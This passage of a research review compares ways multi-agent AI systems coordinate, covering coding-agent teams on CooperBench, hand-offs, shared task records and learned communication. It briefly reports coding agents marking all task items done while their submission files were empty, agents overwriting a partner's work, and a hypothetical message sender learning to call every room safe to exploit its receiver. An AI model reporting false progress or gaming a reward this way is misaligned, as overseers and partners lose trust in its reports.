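| Full team | 31 |
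| Team without formal requests and replies | 35 |

ProKil's *docs* (2026), a developer's notes on these runs, attributes most of the benefit to shared code. Removing the shared folder halved the team's score, which fits this explanation. But the scoring also favoured agents that could merge their own work. If two submissions conflicted, the software tested only one, and the tasks make conflicts likely. The low score for messages alone may therefore reflect unmerged code more than bad messages. The runs also didn't include a pair that worked without messages for comparison.

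With only 50 tasks, small differences mean little. Another set of runs put the single agent ahead of the shared repository, by 27 to 25. CooperBench also ran the main arrangements on the full set of 652 tasks:

| Arrangement | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Full team | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Team without formal requests and replies | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

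The full team's results leave out 16 tasks. If those count as failures, the team's lead over a single agent shrinks from about six percentage points to four. Further adjustments did not reliably help. CooperBench (2026) lists seven changes that the developers tried and reverted. Success rates with these changes were between 52% and 64%, compared with 58% for the version they kept.

### Lost features and broken merges

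Sharing a repository introduced a new failure, in which both agents submitted exactly the same changes. This happened in 32% of the pairs that shared one. CooperBench explains that the agents copied from each other until both had the same feature and neither had the other feature.

However, identical submissions can be correct. ProKil describes a run in which both agents submitted the same 243 lines, which contained both features and passed every test after the developers fixed the scoring software. CooperBench does not report how many of the identical submissions failed, so 32% is an upper limit on how often pairs lost a feature this way.

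None of the teams with a lead submitted identical changes. The lead writes one feature, merges the other agent's feature into its own code, and reruns the tests. This typically takes more than two minutes after the other agent finishes. If the merge goes wrong, both features can fail, so CooperBench's developers call the lead a single point of failure. In 87% of these teams' failures, no tests ran, usually because the merged code could not be applied or loaded.

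Broken merges were almost equally common with and without a lead, occurring on about 34% of all tasks for teams and 35% for pairs with a shared repository. They made up a smaller share of the pairs' failures (72%) because pairs failed more often overall. Teams did better because their code ran and then failed a test on about 5% of tasks, compared with 14% for pairs.

A task list can contain false reports, just as messages can, because agents fill it in themselves. In an early trial with Claude Code, the agents marked all five items as done, yet both submission files were empty. They had saved changes in the shared folder, but the lead agent had never done the final merge. The agents passed the same task after the developers made the submission instructions explicit and added some other features.

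The title of coordinator alone does not seem to help. Destefanis and Aste tested this in teams of eight where two agents had contradictory rules. When the agents couldn't reach the real grading files, teams without a coordinator succeeded in 69 of 91 runs, and teams with one in 69 of 93. Unlike the lead in CooperBench, this coordinator had no specific job.

### Working one after the other

Agents that take turns don't have to predict each other's changes. Mediratta and colleagues let one agent finish before a second started from the resulting code. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8. Cost is the weighted number of tokens relative to a single agent that has both requests.

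| Arrangement | Conflicting requests: success | Cost | Shared interface: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| At the same time, free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| At the same time, with both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
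| Two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

On conflicting requests, a single hand-off more than tripled the success rate of agents working at the same time, at almost the same cost. The best version of messaging, in which agents announced each change and settled it with their partner before continuing, reached only 32% and cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent that had both requests. In six set-ups with open models, a hand-off also raised average success on these requests, from 19% to 60%, matching the single agent.

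When requests conflicted, giving each agent its partner's request word for word worked about as well as a hand-off. But both agents also had instructions to solve both problems, so this was close to doing the whole job twice.

Taking turns becomes impractical in large groups, where the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99. The second agent may also undo the first one's work, which happened in 23% of hand-offs when their requests conflicted. The first agent's request then passed its tests only 37% of the time, compared with 73% when the second agent kept the first one's work.

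Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of hand-offs with overwritten work from 15% to 30% across both kinds of task. Agents with the history often treated their partner's edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without it, they sometimes built on the same code as if it had always been there.

### Claiming tasks in a shared record

Claiming tasks is meant to stop agents from duplicating work. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that conflicting edits fell from 104 to 12 when agents claimed tasks. It tested simple scripted agents, not language models, on a pool of abstract tasks with no real code. The table shows the run with this result, in which many agents competed for the same tasks, and a separate run with 32 agents.

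| Arrangement | First run: conflicting edits | First run: repeated tasks | 32 agents: conflicting edits | 32 agents: share of work repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 104 | 36 | 410 | 78% |
| Claims only | 192 | 180 | 138 | 64% |
| Claims and a record of finished tasks | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0% |

In the first run, claims alone made things worse. A claim stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once one agent has finished, the other can claim the task and repeat it. The fall to 12 also required a record of finished tasks. Sarkar's scripts always checked this record and skipped finished tasks, so they avoided repeated work almost directly because of how they were programmed. Language models may not check the record and skip finished tasks as reliably.

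A "conflicting edit" here means that one agent overwrote a value another had set in a task's record, such as the task's status, so the figure is weak evidence about conflicts in code. In CooperBench, removing the task list cut successes from 31 to 20. That result is more relevant to coding agents, although the list was part of a larger system.

How a record handles simultaneous changes also matters. If two agents each add a label and save the whole record, the second save erases the first label. Sarkar's software stores the additions separately and keeps both.

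### When a record replaces dialogue

Destefanis and Aste required some teams to share all information through files. In teams of eight agents, where each agent held part of a specification or none of it, this cut the tokens the agents wrote by about 42%. In repeat runs with contradictory rules, the average number of messages fell from 134 to 26. Writing a fact once in a file saved agents from repeating it to each teammate. The success rate hardly changed, with 49 of 62 runs succeeding when files were optional and 48 of 60 when they were compulsory.

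On the calculation split into steps, the same rule increased token use by about 10% in teams of eight. In teams of sixteen, it increased token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, although every run succeeded with or without it. These agents were already passing their results through files, so the rule mostly added work.

In these cases, the record replaced dialogue instead of improving the messages. Mediratta and colleagues' hand-offs needed no messages either. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each agent starts from the previous one's saved changes. The agents its developers kept as their best did not use the message system.

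A record works well for facts and finished work, but a team still needs a way to make decisions. The teams of eight that failed over the rounding rule could use both files and messages, but no agent had the job of deciding.

### Keeping track of a partner

Agents also need to know what their partner is doing. In the silent household tasks, asking models to predict their partner's next action usually hurt performance, but Szlatincsán and colleagues found that it did less harm to the two strongest models when they had more information. Without that information, predictions lowered DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 82.3% to 75.2% and raised the average task length from 3,857 to 5,486 simulator steps. When the robots could see each other's actions and shared their object records, predictions lowered success only from 82.4% to 80.0%.

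Making predictions raised the share of planning steps in which the agents mentioned their partner from 10–53% to 55–100%, depending on the model and condition. But the agents often seemed to leave a job undone because they expected their partner to do it. Duplicated work was not the main problem, since unnecessary rearrangements became rarer in 11 of 16 comparisons.

Shared object records alone lowered the success rate of the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B. When its partner's actions were also visible, its success rate rose to 62.3%, slightly above its rate with neither source of information.

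*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) investigates another difficulty: partners may reason about each other to different depths. Suppose two robots must take different boxes. A robot that ignores its partner takes the left box, and a robot that expects its partner to do this takes the right one. If both robots expect this, both go right, so more reasoning about a partner helps only if it fits how that partner reasons.

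Requiring a robot to see an object in place before it agrees that a stage is finished might have prevented the false report about the kettle, but none of these experiments tests this simple check.

### Learning which messages raise the reward

Developers can also train agents to send messages that help the team earn more reward. The simplest way is to treat each message as an action and make the agent more likely to repeat it after the team does well. This is slow because the reward does not show whether the message or something else led to it.

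In 2016, Foerster and co-authors introduced a more direct method called DIAL. During training, the sender's neural network feeds numbers straight into the receiver's. The training software can then calculate how a small change in the message would affect the receiver's error, and adjust the sender to reduce that error. After training, the agents send discrete messages instead.

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, train messages by their effect on the receiver's expected reward. Let Q(o, m, a) be the future reward that a receiver can expect if it has observed o, received message m and taken action a. The value of the message is

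ΔQ(m) = maxₐ Q(o, m, a) − maxₐ Q(o, ∅, a),

where ∅ means no message. It compares the best the receiver can expect with the message and without it.

Suppose a rescuer gains 10 for entering a safe room, loses 10 for entering a burning one and gets 0 for staying out. If 80% of rooms are safe, a rescuer who receives no messages should always enter, which earns 6 on average. A report that a room is safe raises the expected reward to 10, so its ΔQ is 4. A report of fire lowers it to 0, so its ΔQ is −6, even though only this report changes the rescuer's decision.

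The average ΔQ is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. This is the true value of the reports, which save the rescuer from losing 10 in one room out of five. ΔQ is a good measure of a whole way of communicating, but it can undervalue a single warning and overvalue a single piece of good news. A sender might learn to report that every room is safe if the receiver kept believing it. Amoh and colleagues' training also penalises reward estimates that do not match real outcomes, which should limit this problem.

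In one system, agents act in order, starting with those whose leadership would help the team most. Each agent reads the messages from the agents before it, so it can fit its action to theirs.

In one test, three simulated doctors, each of whom could see only the risks in their own specialty, treated 100 patients. The trained team's rewards ended between −70 and −30, compared with about −200 for OMD, an earlier method without learned messages. On four maps from the video game StarCraft, the new method won 59–78% of games, compared with 45–65% for an earlier method with ordered messages and 31–52% for OMD.

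On one map, win rates fell by 12% when Amoh and colleagues removed the training based on ΔQ, and by 9.1% when they removed the ordering. The paper reports exactly the same percentages for the hospital task. Two very different tasks are unlikely to match like this, so one set may be a mistake.

Agents can also learn a code without rewards. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) had two agents move a point along a star-shaped curve by imitating expert examples. Each agent saw one coordinate of the point clearly and the other only roughly or not at all. Each message was two numbers. Training made the agents' messages similar when they described the same moment and different otherwise.

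Each agent also compared its partner's recent messages with the ones it would have sent itself, and used whichever better explained its own past observations.

When both agents could see everything, communication made little difference. As their views narrowed, the talking agents increasingly outperformed agents trained without communication, though they still did worse than a version in which one network had access to both agents' internal states. Switching off messages after training clearly hurt performance only when each agent could not see one coordinate at all.

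### Why a learned code can fail with a new partner

In both experiments, agents worked with partners they had trained with. In Nomura and colleagues' method, the similarity of two messages depends only on the distance between them. Rotating both agents' codes by 90 degrees would therefore leave every similarity unchanged, and a pair that learned the rotated code could do just as well. But if an agent from that pair worked with an agent from a pair that learned the original code, each would misread the position the other reported.

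The same thing can happen in the two-coin task, where 1 can stand for either heads or tails. If half the pairs learn each code, agents paired at random across training runs will succeed half the time, no better than a good silent team.

Training with randomly relabelled signals, as in other-play, would stop agents from relying on an arbitrary code. But in this task it would also stop them from learning any code, because only convention links 1 to heads. Agents that write in English already share a convention, since both know what "heads" means.
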